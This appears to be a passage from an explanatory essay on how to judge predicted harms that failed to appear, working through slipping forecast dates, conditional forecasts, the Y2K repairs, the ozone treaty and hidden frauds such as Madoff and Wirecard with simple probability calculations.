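The expected date has slipped by three years in six, or half a year per year. Each year that passes therefore brings the failure only half a year closer. If that continues, the remaining seven years will take 14, and the dam will fail in 2040. In general:

years to go at the present rate of slippage = years remaining / (1 − slippage per year)

With a slippage of 0.9, seven years would become 70. With a slippage of 1, the date would never arrive.

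This calculation makes sense if the engineer claimed to know how fast the danger was growing. For example, the engineer might have measured a crack in the dam in 2020 and said that, at its current rate, it would reach a dangerous length in ten years. By 2026 it should have grown six-tenths of the way to that length. If seven years still remain at the original rate, it has grown only three-tenths of the way, half as fast as the engineer expected. The argument about the crack may be sound, but the engineer was wrong about the rate. At half the rate, the remaining growth would take fourteen years, so 2040 is a better guess than 2033 unless something has changed.

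But an engineer who made no mistake could have produced the same table. Suppose the engineer thought in 2020 that the dam would certainly fail by 2040 and that every date until then was equally likely. The average of those dates is 2030. If the dam is still standing in 2022, only the dates from 2022 to 2040 remain, and their average is 2031. If it is still standing in 2026, the average is 2033. The expected date slips by half a year every year just because the early dates have passed.

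This engineer gave 2040 as the last possible date from the start. Anyone who extrapolated the slippage and predicted that the dam would fail in 2040 would be mistaking the latest date for the most likely one. It helps to ask for a latest date as well as an expected one, because the expected date can move without the engineer changing their mind. If the latest date moves too, the engineer has changed the forecast and should be able to say what new evidence justified it.

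A steady risk produces even more slippage. If the hazard rate is 10% a year, the average wait is ten years, and it is still ten years if the harm has not happened after one year or after twenty. Someone who believes in such a risk could say "about ten years from now" in 2020, 2030 and 2040 without making an error or learning anything new. The predicted date keeps moving because the risk is constant, even though the forecaster sounds like someone whose prophecy keeps failing.

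A missed date therefore counts only against someone who predicted one. Years without the harm still count against someone who claimed a steady 10% yearly risk. A person should not switch between the two kinds of claim when the evidence goes against one. Someone who used a measured trend to predict a harm for 2030 cannot say in 2031 that they only ever meant a steady yearly risk.

The same distinction matters when people revise the date by which they expect very powerful AI. Some base the date on a measurable trend, while others summarise a wide range of possible dates.

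The simplest way to tell which kind of claim someone is making is to ask, when they first give the date, what should be visible halfway there. The engineer with the crack can say how many centimetres it should measure by then. The person who thinks every date is equally likely expects no particular sign, and should say so in 2020 rather than in 2030.

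## Test the claim that action prevented the harm

Suppose the owners believe the engineer and reinforce the dam, and it is still standing in 2040. The forecast did not come true, perhaps because they acted on it. The engineer will probably say so, but could say the same if the dam had never been in danger.

### Self-defeating prophecies

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank that collapses because its depositors hear a rumour of collapse and all withdraw their money. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, in which people hear a prediction and change their behaviour so much that it fails. Merton thought such effects occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. Likewise, no advisory in Japan can stop an earthquake,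 but a forecast of how many people an earthquake will kill could turn out wrong if it persuades people to move to higher ground.

Merton noticed that when a prediction of a bank's failure causes the bank to fail, the person who made it will cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. A self-defeating prophecy, which leads people to prevent what it predicts, invites the opposite mistake. The better people prepare, the less damage they see, and the easier it is to believe that they need not have prepared. This preparedness paradox is real, but appealing to it doesn't prove that preparation prevented the harm, because people who prepare for a threat that doesn't exist also see no damage from it.

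### Ask for two probabilities

A single probability of collapse depends on both how dangerous the dam is and whether the owners will act. If the engineer says 80%, the owners reinforce the dam and it stands, the Brier penalty is 0.64, which is a very poor score even if the engineer was right about the danger.

The remedy is to ask for two probabilities of failure, one if the owners act and one if they don't. The engineer might say 10% with the reinforcement and 80% without it. If the owners do the work and the dam stands, the 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01. The 80% forecast can't be scored, because nobody can observe the same dam over the same years without the reinforcement.

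So only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored, and if the owners act, it will be the 10%, not the 80% that gave them a reason to spend the money. An engineer who expects them to act could say 99% instead of 80% without hurting their score. An engineer who believes both forecasts expects an average penalty of 0.09 if the owners act and 0.16 if they don't, so one who cared only about the score would exaggerate the danger to get the work done.

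Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for a related problem, in which a machine-learning model's predictions change the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction stable if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it.

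If the chance that the dam's owners act equals the probability of collapse the engineer announces, then the actual chance of collapse is 0.8 − 0.7 × the announced probability.

| Announced chance of collapse | Actual chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 47% | 47% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 10% |

The only single forecast that stays accurate after owners react to it is 47%, and if an engineer gives that number, nearly half of such dams will collapse. Forecasting 100% will save most of them, but the forecast will be badly wrong. The two conditional forecasts avoid this conflict between accuracy and safety because they stay correct whatever the owners decide.

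Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly refitting a model to the latest results leads to a stable prediction, provided that people don't react too strongly to the predictions and some technical conditions hold. If an engineer announced an 80% risk and 24% of dams collapsed, she would announce 24% next, and then 63% might collapse. If she kept updating this way, her forecast would eventually settle near 47%. But that forecast could match the record perfectly without showing how likely a dam is to collapse if nobody reinforces it.

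*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when past data can reveal the effect of a prediction. If engineers warn about every dam with a large crack and about no others, the records can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the crack. One solution is to partly randomize who gets a warning or who acts on it. Few dam owners would agree to that, so an investigator usually has to look for people who happened not to act.

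### Four tests

Someone who claims that action prevented a harm should be able to answer four questions, in this order:

1. Did people do enough, and early enough, to make a difference?
2. Did their action affect the mechanism that was supposed to cause the harm?
3. What did inspectors find before anyone made repairs?
4. What happened to those who did little?

The same questions apply to pollution controls, vaccination campaigns and the safeguards that companies put on AI models. The last question is often the hardest to answer, and without an answer a dispute can go on for decades, as it did over most of the forests in Hansen and Tickner's acid rain case. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is an unusually useful case because people at the time named whole countries that they thought had done too little.

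### The Y2K fault and its repair

Early programmers had little storage space, so they wrote years with two digits. A program that reads 00 as 1900 can miscalculate ages, interest and expiry dates, or stop working. Failures began long before 2000. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international Y2K teams, recalls that in the late 1980s a British grocer's computer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because it read the use-by date, 01/00, as January 1900.

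Programmers could fix the code by giving the year four digits. Where there was no room for the extra digits, according to an article in The Conversation, they made the program treat 00 to 50, for example, as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s. Chips inside lifts, pumps and other machines, known as embedded systems, were harder to fix because someone had to replace the hardware.

People gave at least three warnings about this fault, and each needs its own entry on the form. Programmers warned that business software would produce errors or stop unless someone repaired it. Survivalists and some more sober people warned that failures would spread through power, telephone and banking networks until society broke down. A US Senate committee warned that countries which had started late would suffer serious disruption. In September 1999 the committee was particularly worried about China, Russia,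 Italy and several oil producers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. It thought severe supply chain disruptions were likely.

In December 1999, few people expected a breakdown of society. Ipsos (1999) polled people in 21 countries and territories that month. Of those with an opinion, 8% expected serious and widespread disruption, and only 2% of those in the United States did.

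The Y2K repairs easily pass the test of scale and timing, at least in the richer English-speaking countries. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, dates the main effort to 1995–1999. Nobody knows the total cost. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. *Scientific American* gave more than $250 billion for all spending, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion. For the United States, the Senate committee listed estimates from about $100 billion to $225 billion. Organisations had no common method of counting, and some of the money went on new systems they would have bought anyway.

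Most of the work also passes the mechanism test, because programmers changed the date code itself. Some organisations only set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation, which could limit the harm from a failure but would not prevent one.

### What people found before and after the date

In surveys taken before 1 January 2000, more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K failures, according to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down on 29 December 1999 while technicians were testing it. Stuart Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that in spring 1999 engineers found the Y2K fault in systems that monitored nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine. Without repairs,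 operators would have had to shut the reactors down, leaving people short of electricity in winter.

Tests of embedded chips, however, provided serious evidence against a breakdown of society, because fears about power stations and other infrastructure depended heavily on those chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% of the chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, their estimate was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

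After 1 January 2000, the Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. A court computer in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. A ground station for American spy satellites failed shortly after midnight, Greenwich time. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) mentions problems at two Spanish nuclear reactors. None of the reported failures caused serious disruption. The committee had not verified each report or confirmed that Y2K was the cause, but it thought that many failures never became public. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries.

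These failures show that the fault was real and that repairers missed some of it, but not how much damage the repairs prevented. If repairers missed one fault in 100, there would have been about 100 times as many failures without the repairs, but nobody knows what share they missed. Repairers also tended to fix the most important systems first, so the remaining failures were probably milder than the ones they prevented.

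### Italy, Russia, South Korea and small firms

Italy seemed the best test of what happens to a rich country that does little about the Y2K bug. Its government didn't start a programme until January 1999, and The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* quotes a minister apologising for "starting this a little late". The economist John Quiggin notes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that, months before the deadline, the head of the Italian effort thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Yet the Senate committee's list of problems in Italy contains little worse than lost court records, faulty medical equipment and errors in telephone bills.

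In Russia's far east, a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating. The committee's list includes a South Korean apartment building that lost heat and hot water, and various problems at an aluminium plant there. According to the article in The Conversation, people often cite South Korea as another country that did little and escaped. In the United States, many of the 23 million small businesses were not ready, but few reported trouble.

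The Cooperation Center, which strongly defended the repairs, said it saw no significant differences in outcome between those who started early and those who started late. It also calculated how much each of 50 countries had spent, adjusted for how many automated systems it had, and the figures ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. If spending was a good measure of protection, Bulgaria should have had severe problems in January.

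But spending was a poor measure of preparation, because repairs had become much cheaper. In 1996 people expected to pay $1 or $2 to repair each line of code. Better automatic tools then cut the cost to a few cents. A country that started late could therefore do the same work for a small fraction of the money, and its low budget would make it look unprepared.

### Quiggin's case against the repairs

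Quiggin doubted the warnings before 2000 and concluded afterwards that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired the few systems that had to work continuously and corrected the rest only when faults appeared, an approach called "fix on failure". People had always coped with computers' date errors. He also argued that sensible designers would not have made a machine's safety depend on the date, because a chip loses the date when it loses power.

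He also explained why so few managers took this advice. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if all went well and a lot of blame, perhaps a lawsuit, if something failed. Recommending that everything be repaired was safe either way, because a quiet January could always count as a success. These incentives are a good reason to suspect that organisations overspent, but they don't show how dangerous the fault was.

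Quiggin says that evidence available early in 1999 should have been enough to justify the cheaper policy, though elsewhere in the paper he says the evidence was decisive by the middle of that year. His main evidence is that little went wrong during 1999, even though many accounting systems were already processing dates in 2000. Quiggin's 2004 working paper of the same title cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of failures would come in 1999, 10% on 1 January and 55% during the rest of 2000. He argued that since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

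That estimate needs a margin of error. Suppose each critical failure had a 35% chance of occurring in 1999. If there were going to be ten, the chance of seeing none that year would be about 1%, but if there were going to be two, it would be 42%. A year without critical failures was therefore strong evidence against many of them and weak evidence against one or two. It was also better evidence about some systems than others. An accounting program might process dates in 2000 months early, while a controller in a power station would not reach 2000 until midnight on 31 December.

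Very little of this evidence existed early in 1999. That February, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist. The reassuring tests of chips came months later. Thomas grew confident during the year because failures were not increasing as the date approached, although he still filled his baths with water. Quiggin's argument is much stronger for the last months of 1999 than for the first. By then organisations had spent much of the money, so changing policy would have saved only part of it.

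The dispute is also narrower than it first seems. In his later essay *Y2K* and his replies to readers, Quiggin agrees that mission-critical systems such as satellite navigation needed attention. He sat on the board of a government body that mostly published reports, and he objected to official advice to check even the microwave ovens. One of the programmers who replied had worked on systems for medical laboratories, where samples spoil and some tests are urgent. Both may have been right about the systems they knew.

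### How the defenders explain the quiet

People who defend the repairs say that the unprepared had more protection than anyone realised, partly because they used other people's work. Suppliers sent out corrected software worldwide, and engineers published lists of faulty equipment. Umpleby adds that only six to eight manufacturers made the most worrying control systems, which were common in power grids, pipelines and chemical plants.

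Quiggin objects that shared work could not have helped much if, as people had claimed, every device needed its own check. He also asks why, if shared work did help, Australia didn't wait and copy other countries too. The first objection weakens the original warning more than the explanation that shared work helped. The Cooperation Center said that early starters had to search everywhere because nobody knew where the faults were, and that serious faults turned out to be in only a few kinds of equipment. Late starters could go straight to those. On the second objection, Australia might have saved money by waiting, but not every country could wait for another to do the search.

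The defenders also say that many countries depended less on computers. This is plausible for poor countries, but Quiggin reasonably calls it absurd for Italy. Making this argument also means conceding that part of the warning was wrong. According to a January 2000 New York Times News Service story, reprinted by the Cult Education Institute, the simplest and most embarrassing explanation was that analysts had badly overestimated the world's dependence on computers.

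The best explanation for Italy is that companies had made repairs without telling the government. When Italy's Y2K coordinator contacted the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with the utilities. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget included help for its suppliers in Asia and overtime pay for staff who kept paging and radio networks running in Italy.

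This is a rescue explanation, so it matters whether anyone gave it before 1 January 2000. Robin Guenier wrote in *Y2K aftermath*, published in 2000, that the Italian government and large companies had certainly not ignored the problem. But Taskforce 2000, the British group he ran, had told travellers in November 1999 to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. Umpleby has better evidence. In autumn 1999, American embassies asked multinational companies about local utilities and learned that the utilities were in good shape. By November, the US government had decided not to evacuate its citizens or send large stocks of emergency supplies abroad. So some people knew about the quiet repairs beforehand.

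### What the escape of the unprepared is worth

We can now estimate how much the lack of disruption in these places should change someone's mind. Suppose that person starts with even odds that the fault was grave, meaning that it would have badly disrupted most places that did nothing about it. Suppose also that a place that seemed unprepared had a 30% chance of escaping disruption if the fault was grave, and a 95% chance if it was not. Seeing such a place escape then lowers the probability that the fault was grave from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.95), or 24%.

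Those who prepared well might have had a 95% chance of escaping harm if the fault was serious, because they had repaired it, and a 99% chance if it was not. Their escape would then lower the probability that the fault was serious only from 50% to 49%. A quiet New Year in New York or London was therefore almost no evidence about whether the repairs had been necessary.

The defenders are really arguing that 30% is too low. The more hidden protection the unprepared had, the less their escape shows.

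| Chance that the unprepared escape if the fault was grave | Probability that it was grave, after they escape |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 49% |

For Italy's power and telephone companies, 70% seems fairer than 30%, because there is independent evidence that someone had made the repairs. Small firms had less such help, so their escape is stronger evidence that the fault was not serious for them. Guenier says their problems were simpler and they could write invoices by hand while they fixed the computer. That explains why they escaped, but it also supports Quiggin's view that fixing computers only when they failed was enough for small firms.

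Italy, Russia, South Korea and small firms used many of the same software updates and lists of faulty equipment, so if those protected one of them, they probably helped to protect the others. Treating the four as independent tests, at 30% each, would reduce the probability to about 1%, which is too low.

### Which Y2K warnings survive

The technical warning was right about many business programs, which would have failed or produced wrong results without repairs, as people found both in tests and after the date. It was too broad in covering almost every device with a chip in it.

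The evidence does not support the warning of social collapse. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, came close to making two conditional forecasts. In November 1999, according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999), he expected American power, telephone and banking systems to make a successful transition after the repairs, and they did. In January 2000 he said that if nobody had done any more work in the previous two years, the world as people knew it would have ended. Nobody can score that forecast, but we can check the arguments for it, and the most frightening one, about embedded chips, was wrong. The Cooperation Center also reported that operators had handled the problems that occurred in critical infrastructure without interrupting service.

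Newsday quotes Koskinen as saying that everyone he knew who worked on Y2K believed they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". Their opinion deserves some weight because they had seen the faults in their own systems. But a programmer who found a serious error in a bank's software was not much better placed than anyone else to judge whether a country could have coped with many such errors at once.

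The Senate committee's warning about unprepared countries did not come true either. The committee later gave several reasons, including that it had poor information about how much those countries relied on computers and how much work they did in the last two months of 1999. It had been wrong about both how exposed and how unprepared they were. Prevention partly explains why the warning did not come true, but the committee did not know that work was happening when it gave the warning.

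### The ozone layer

The claim that action prevented a disaster is much stronger for the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit the gases, and later tightened the limits. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere peaked in 1993 and then began to fall.

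The action was therefore large and addressed the cause, and scientists had measured the damage beforehand. But nobody can compare countries that acted with countries that didn't, because the gases spread around the whole world. Scientists have instead used computer models to simulate the "world avoided", in which nobody limited the gases.

Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, assumed that production would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By about 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

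These figures depend on the chemistry, on how well the model represents the atmosphere, and on the assumed growth. Scientists can test the chemistry in a laboratory, and they can run the model with actual emissions to see whether it reproduces the measured ozone losses. They can't test the assumed growth of 3% a year, which would double production about every 23 years. Some governments had restricted CFCs in spray cans before the treaty and might have gone further without it. The 2065 figure estimates what would have happened without any limits, so it may overstate what the treaty alone prevented.

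*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015) covers a shorter period, so its results depend less on decades of assumed growth. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold conditions of 2011.

Nobody could have built an equally reliable model of a world without Y2K repairs. It would have needed to include the date code in millions of separate systems, which systems depended on one another, and how quickly people could have worked around failures. Many organisations had no list of their own systems until they began to look for the bug.

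## Test the claim that the harm is hidden

When no repair or policy can explain why a predicted harm hasn't appeared, the person who gave the warning may say it happened and someone is hiding it. The lack of visible harm doesn't refute this, because well-hidden harm wouldn't be visible either. The claim is worth considering when someone benefits from hiding the harm, is able to hide it, and controls what inspectors see.

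Bernard Madoff, a New York broker who also managed other people's savings, met all three conditions. He lived on his clients' money, and his own firm printed the statements that reported their earnings. He was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, and he confessed in December 2008.

### Sixteen years of complaints

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had heard about Madoff many times before he confessed. Its Inspector General, David Kotz, investigated why it had missed the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) listed six substantive complaints the SEC had received.

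| Date | Source | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an associate of Madoff | "100%" safe investments with steady high returns, all placed through Madoff |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an options specialist | The returns were impossible; the last version called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could copy the returns, and Madoff might not be trading the options he claimed |
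| April 2004 | Another investment firm's internal emails, which SEC examiners found | A step-by-step argument that the options trading could not be real |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | Suspected a huge and long-running scheme, and had withdrawn more than $5 million |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's money with his own firm's, and kept two sets of records |

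Two magazines also questioned in 2001 how Madoff's returns could be so steady. Markopolos's three submissions developed one argument, so they count as one warning. But the hedge fund manager and the other investment firm had raised the same doubt about the options, apparently independently, which made it less likely that Markopolos had made a mistake.

### Signs that an outsider could check

Madoff called his strategy "split-strike conversion". He said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies that together tracked the S&P 100 stock index, sold call options on the index and bought put options on it. Selling the calls would bring in cash but give up some of the gain if the market rose a lot, and the puts would limit the loss if it fell. A fund run this way should rise and fall with the market, but less steeply.

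In *Requested Files*, which he sent to the SEC's Boston office, Harry Markopolos (2001) noted that Madoff's fund reported 3 losing months out of 87, while the market had 26. In August 1998, when the market fell by 14.58%, Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. A similar product that Markopolos's own firm had sold for years lost money in bad months, though less than the market did.

There were also too few options for Madoff's strategy. On 2 May 2000, investors held 102,745 call contracts on the index at the Chicago exchange. Each covered $100 times the index level of 776.75, so together they covered about $8 billion of shares. The strategy required Madoff to sell calls on as much stock as he owned. Markopolos put his holdings at $3 billion to $7 billion, so Madoff alone would have needed between 38% and 88% of the contracts. In his covering email, Markopolos passed on an estimate that the fund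 had grown to more than $12 billion, which was more than all the contracts could cover.

The finance professor Jayanth Varma later read the 2005 submission and found its argument about options valid. He also agreed that the strategy, if Madoff had really followed it, would have earned about as much as Treasury bills.

These signs did not prove that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, and Markopolos gave the SEC two other possibilities. Madoff might be brilliant or lucky, in which case Markopolos was "an idiot" for wasting its time. Or the returns might be real but come from something like front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of customers' orders and profits at their expense. Markopolos wrote that he had suspicions but no hard evidence of fraud. He later claimed, in *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme*, that four hours of research in February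 2000 had proved the fraud mathematically. His earlier, more modest account was more useful to the SEC because it set out possibilities the agency could test.

Some of his other evidence was weak. The 2005 submission listed 29 red flags. *Time*'s *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that parts of the submission were little more than "rumor or innuendo". The *Time* writer disagreed, but admitted that hindsight helped.

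### Whom the examiners asked

If Madoff owned the shares listed on his clients' statements, those shares should have appeared in the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps track of securities for the whole American industry. The SEC could have asked DTC for those records and compared them with the statements. It carried out three examinations and two investigations in response to the complaints, but Kotz found that it never checked Madoff's trading with an independent source.

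In 1992 the SEC did look at DTC records, but it got them from Madoff. It also made sure his associate's customers got their money back, apparently without considering that Madoff might have taken that money from other clients.

A Washington team carried out the next examination, mainly in 2004. Its staff drafted a letter asking the NASD, the brokers' own regulatory body, for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. A New York team examined Madoff in 2005 and didn't know about the Washington examination until Madoff told one of the teams about the other.

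The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how the New York team came close to discovering the fraud. Madoff had said that Barclays handled his trades in London, so the team wrote to the bank, which replied that his firm had recently opened an account there, with no recent transactions, and that the bank's British affiliate also did business with a Madoff company. Nobody contacted the affiliate. Madoff told the team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". One examiner wondered who could be on the other side of the options trades. Madoff said that he no longer used options, and the team did not pursue the question.

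The last investigation began after Markopolos's 2005 submission. Its staff attorney, Simona Suh, had never handled a Ponzi case. In testimony to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009), she recalled that her team soon stopped worrying about false returns because Madoff gave his clients account statements and trade confirmations. But his firm produced those documents as part of the fraud. Suh asked her supervisor whether to contact the people Markopolos had named, and the supervisor said no. Her colleagues asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. The NASD reported that he held none, and the team took no further steps.

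After Madoff confessed, outside experts working for the Inspector General ran the check that the examiners had skipped. They chose 14 of the stocks that Madoff claimed to have traded for one client fund over a few days in March 2005. For each stock, on every day they compared, the fund's statements showed more trading than industry records showed for Madoff's entire firm. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that a client fund's statement for January 2005 listed $2.5 billion of shares in the largest American companies, while DTC's records showed that Madoff held less than $18 million.

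### How clean inspections protected Madoff

Markopolos's 2005 submission also went to Peter Lamore, an examiner from the New York team. In an email to colleagues, *RE: Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, Lamore (2005) called its contents "basically the same allegations we have heard before". He admitted that talk of a Ponzi scheme had spooked him at first. He felt better after reading the analysis, because he thought Markopolos wanted a reward and understood Madoff's business less well than the examiners did.

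Much of what the examiners understood had come from Madoff. Suh learned from Lamore that they had also been looking for front-running. The SEC had heard the Ponzi allegation before but had never tested it.

Ruling out front-running should have made a Ponzi scheme seem more likely. Suppose an examiner thought there was a 60% chance that Madoff was honest, a 20% chance that he was front-running and a 20% chance that he was running a Ponzi scheme. If an examination ruled out front-running completely, the chance of a Ponzi scheme would rise to 20 in 80, or 25%.

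The examiners ruled out front-running based on trades that Madoff had invented as part of his Ponzi scheme. He seemed to hold large positions for long periods and to trade while the New York market was closed, and Suh reasonably found this convincing.

The SEC examinations that missed Madoff's fraud also helped it grow by bringing him new clients. Kotz found that when investors hesitated, Madoff told them the SEC had examined his firm, and that this reassured some of them.

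Personal judgements played some part. According to Time, a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and would not pick up the thick file he had brought. Suh testified that she gave little thought to his motives. The Boston office had told her team that some of his earlier tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing, and she thought this made him more credible. She was concerned that he had no inside knowledge of the fraud. That was a good reason not to rely on his word, but her team could have asked DTC for its records without relying on it.

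Kotz found no evidence that the staff who examined Madoff had an improper connection that influenced their work, or that senior officials interfered. Madoff could hide the fraud without a conspiracy inside the SEC because the people who questioned him were inexperienced and believed his answers.

### What a clean inspection is worth

An inspection that finds nothing is evidence of honesty only to the extent that it would have caught a fraud. If honest firms always pass, and each check catches a fraction c of frauds, then after n independent clean checks:

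odds of fraud afterwards = odds before × (1 − c)^n

The table shows the result for someone who starts with a 20% suspicion.

| Share of frauds that each check catches | After one clean check | After three clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19% | 18% |
| 1 in 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 19 in 20 | 1.2% | 0.003% |

Three fairly good checks reduce the suspicion from 20% to 7%, but three poor ones reduce it only to 18%. It would take 58 poor checks to reduce it as much as one that catches 19 frauds in 20. Comparing Madoff's statements with DTC's records would have been a check of that strength, while asking Madoff about his trades was probably closer to a poor one.

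The checks must also be independent. If three inspectors ask the same suspect the same questions, a lie that satisfies one of them will probably satisfy the others. In the extreme case, three checks that each catch one fraud in three catch no more frauds together than a single check would, and the suspicion stays at 14%.

If a check could never have found the fraud, passing it leaves the suspicion at 20%. A clean report should raise the suspicion only if a guilty firm is more likely than an honest one to pass. Some believers in a cover-up still treat every clean report as further proof of how thorough the cover-up is.

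### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, passed its audits for years. The *Financial Times* had questioned its accounts since 2015, and in January 2019 it reported that an executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. Reporters who visited the addresses of Wirecard's business partners in the Philippines found an ordinary family living at one of them.

The German regulator, BaFin, responded by investigating the critics. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists for suspected market manipulation. BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, because short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had attacked Wirecard before. But it could have investigated the short sellers and still asked whether Wirecard had the money.

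After the newspaper published more internal documents in October 2019, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to clear its name. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that most of the profits from 2016 to 2018 were real. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in accounts at two Philippine banks. In June both banks said the documents showing this were false. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

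Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had approved the accounts every year until then. The *Financial Times* reported that, for three years, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about cash the bank supposedly held. As with Madoff, the auditors' approval was worth little because the evidence came from the people under suspicion.

### How much fraud goes undetected

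Judging an accusation like Markopolos's requires a base rate for hidden fraud, which is hard to estimate because researchers can count only the frauds that someone has found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, addresses this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. All its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and regulators looked at them much more closely.

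Dyck and colleagues reasoned that if Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud that came to light among them must be fraud that usually stays hidden. For example, if the scrutiny exposed fraud at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients but only 1 in 100 similar companies, people would normally be catching about one fraud in three. They found roughly that rate, and estimated that about 10% of large American listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% range of 7% to 14%.

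By these figures, about 10 in every 100 large companies are committing fraud, and about 3 of those 10 get caught. Of the 97 companies not caught, 7 are committing fraud, or about 1 in 14.

The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been typical. If they were worse than average, as people might suspect after Enron, less fraud is hidden elsewhere than the estimate implies. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies before the collapse and did not find that Andersen's had been worse. More fraud could also be hidden than the estimate implies, because the new auditors and investors must have missed some. Most of the frauds in the estimate were far less serious than Madoff's, which wasn't at a listed company.

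A 1 in 14 chance is high enough that a specific accusation is worth checking, but most companies with a clean record still deserve it. The method can also be useful outside finance. When people suddenly start examining a group more closely, for reasons unrelated to any wrongdoing, what they find is a guide to what is being missed elsewhere.

### Accusations that no check could settle

In December 2012 the investor Bill Ackman announced he had bet about $1 billion against Herbalife, which sells diet shakes and supplements through a network of members. He called it a pyramid scheme, meaning its members made money mainly by recruiting others rather than selling to the public. He expected regulators to shut it down and the shares to become worthless.

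Ackman's campaign lasted five years. Herbalife changed auditors in 2013, for unrelated reasons, and the new firm re-examined three years of accounts and found no material errors. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Herbalife of deceiving members about how much they could earn. The company paid $200 million and agreed to base most of its rewards on documented sales to real customers. The commission neither called Herbalife a pyramid scheme nor cleared it of being one. Ackman gave up his bet in early 2018, when the shares cost about twice as much as before his announcement.

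Ackman was right that many members had been misled, but wrong about the collapse. Little of the harm was hidden in the way that Madoff's empty accounts were. Herbalife published figures showing that most members earned little or nothing, and the two sides disagreed about what those figures meant. Herbalife had not properly tracked how much of its product reached customers outside the network, which was the most useful missing fact. Even with that number, the two sides would have had to agree on how much outside selling was enough to rule out a pyramid scheme. The clean audit didn't settle the matter either, because a pyramid scheme can keep accurate accounts.

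Some people who had predicted a collapse at the start of 2000 claimed that it had happened and that governments were covering it up. A government might want to hide a collapse, but it could not hide a power cut from the people who lost power.

| Accusation | Specific discrepancy | Test | Result that would have ended it |
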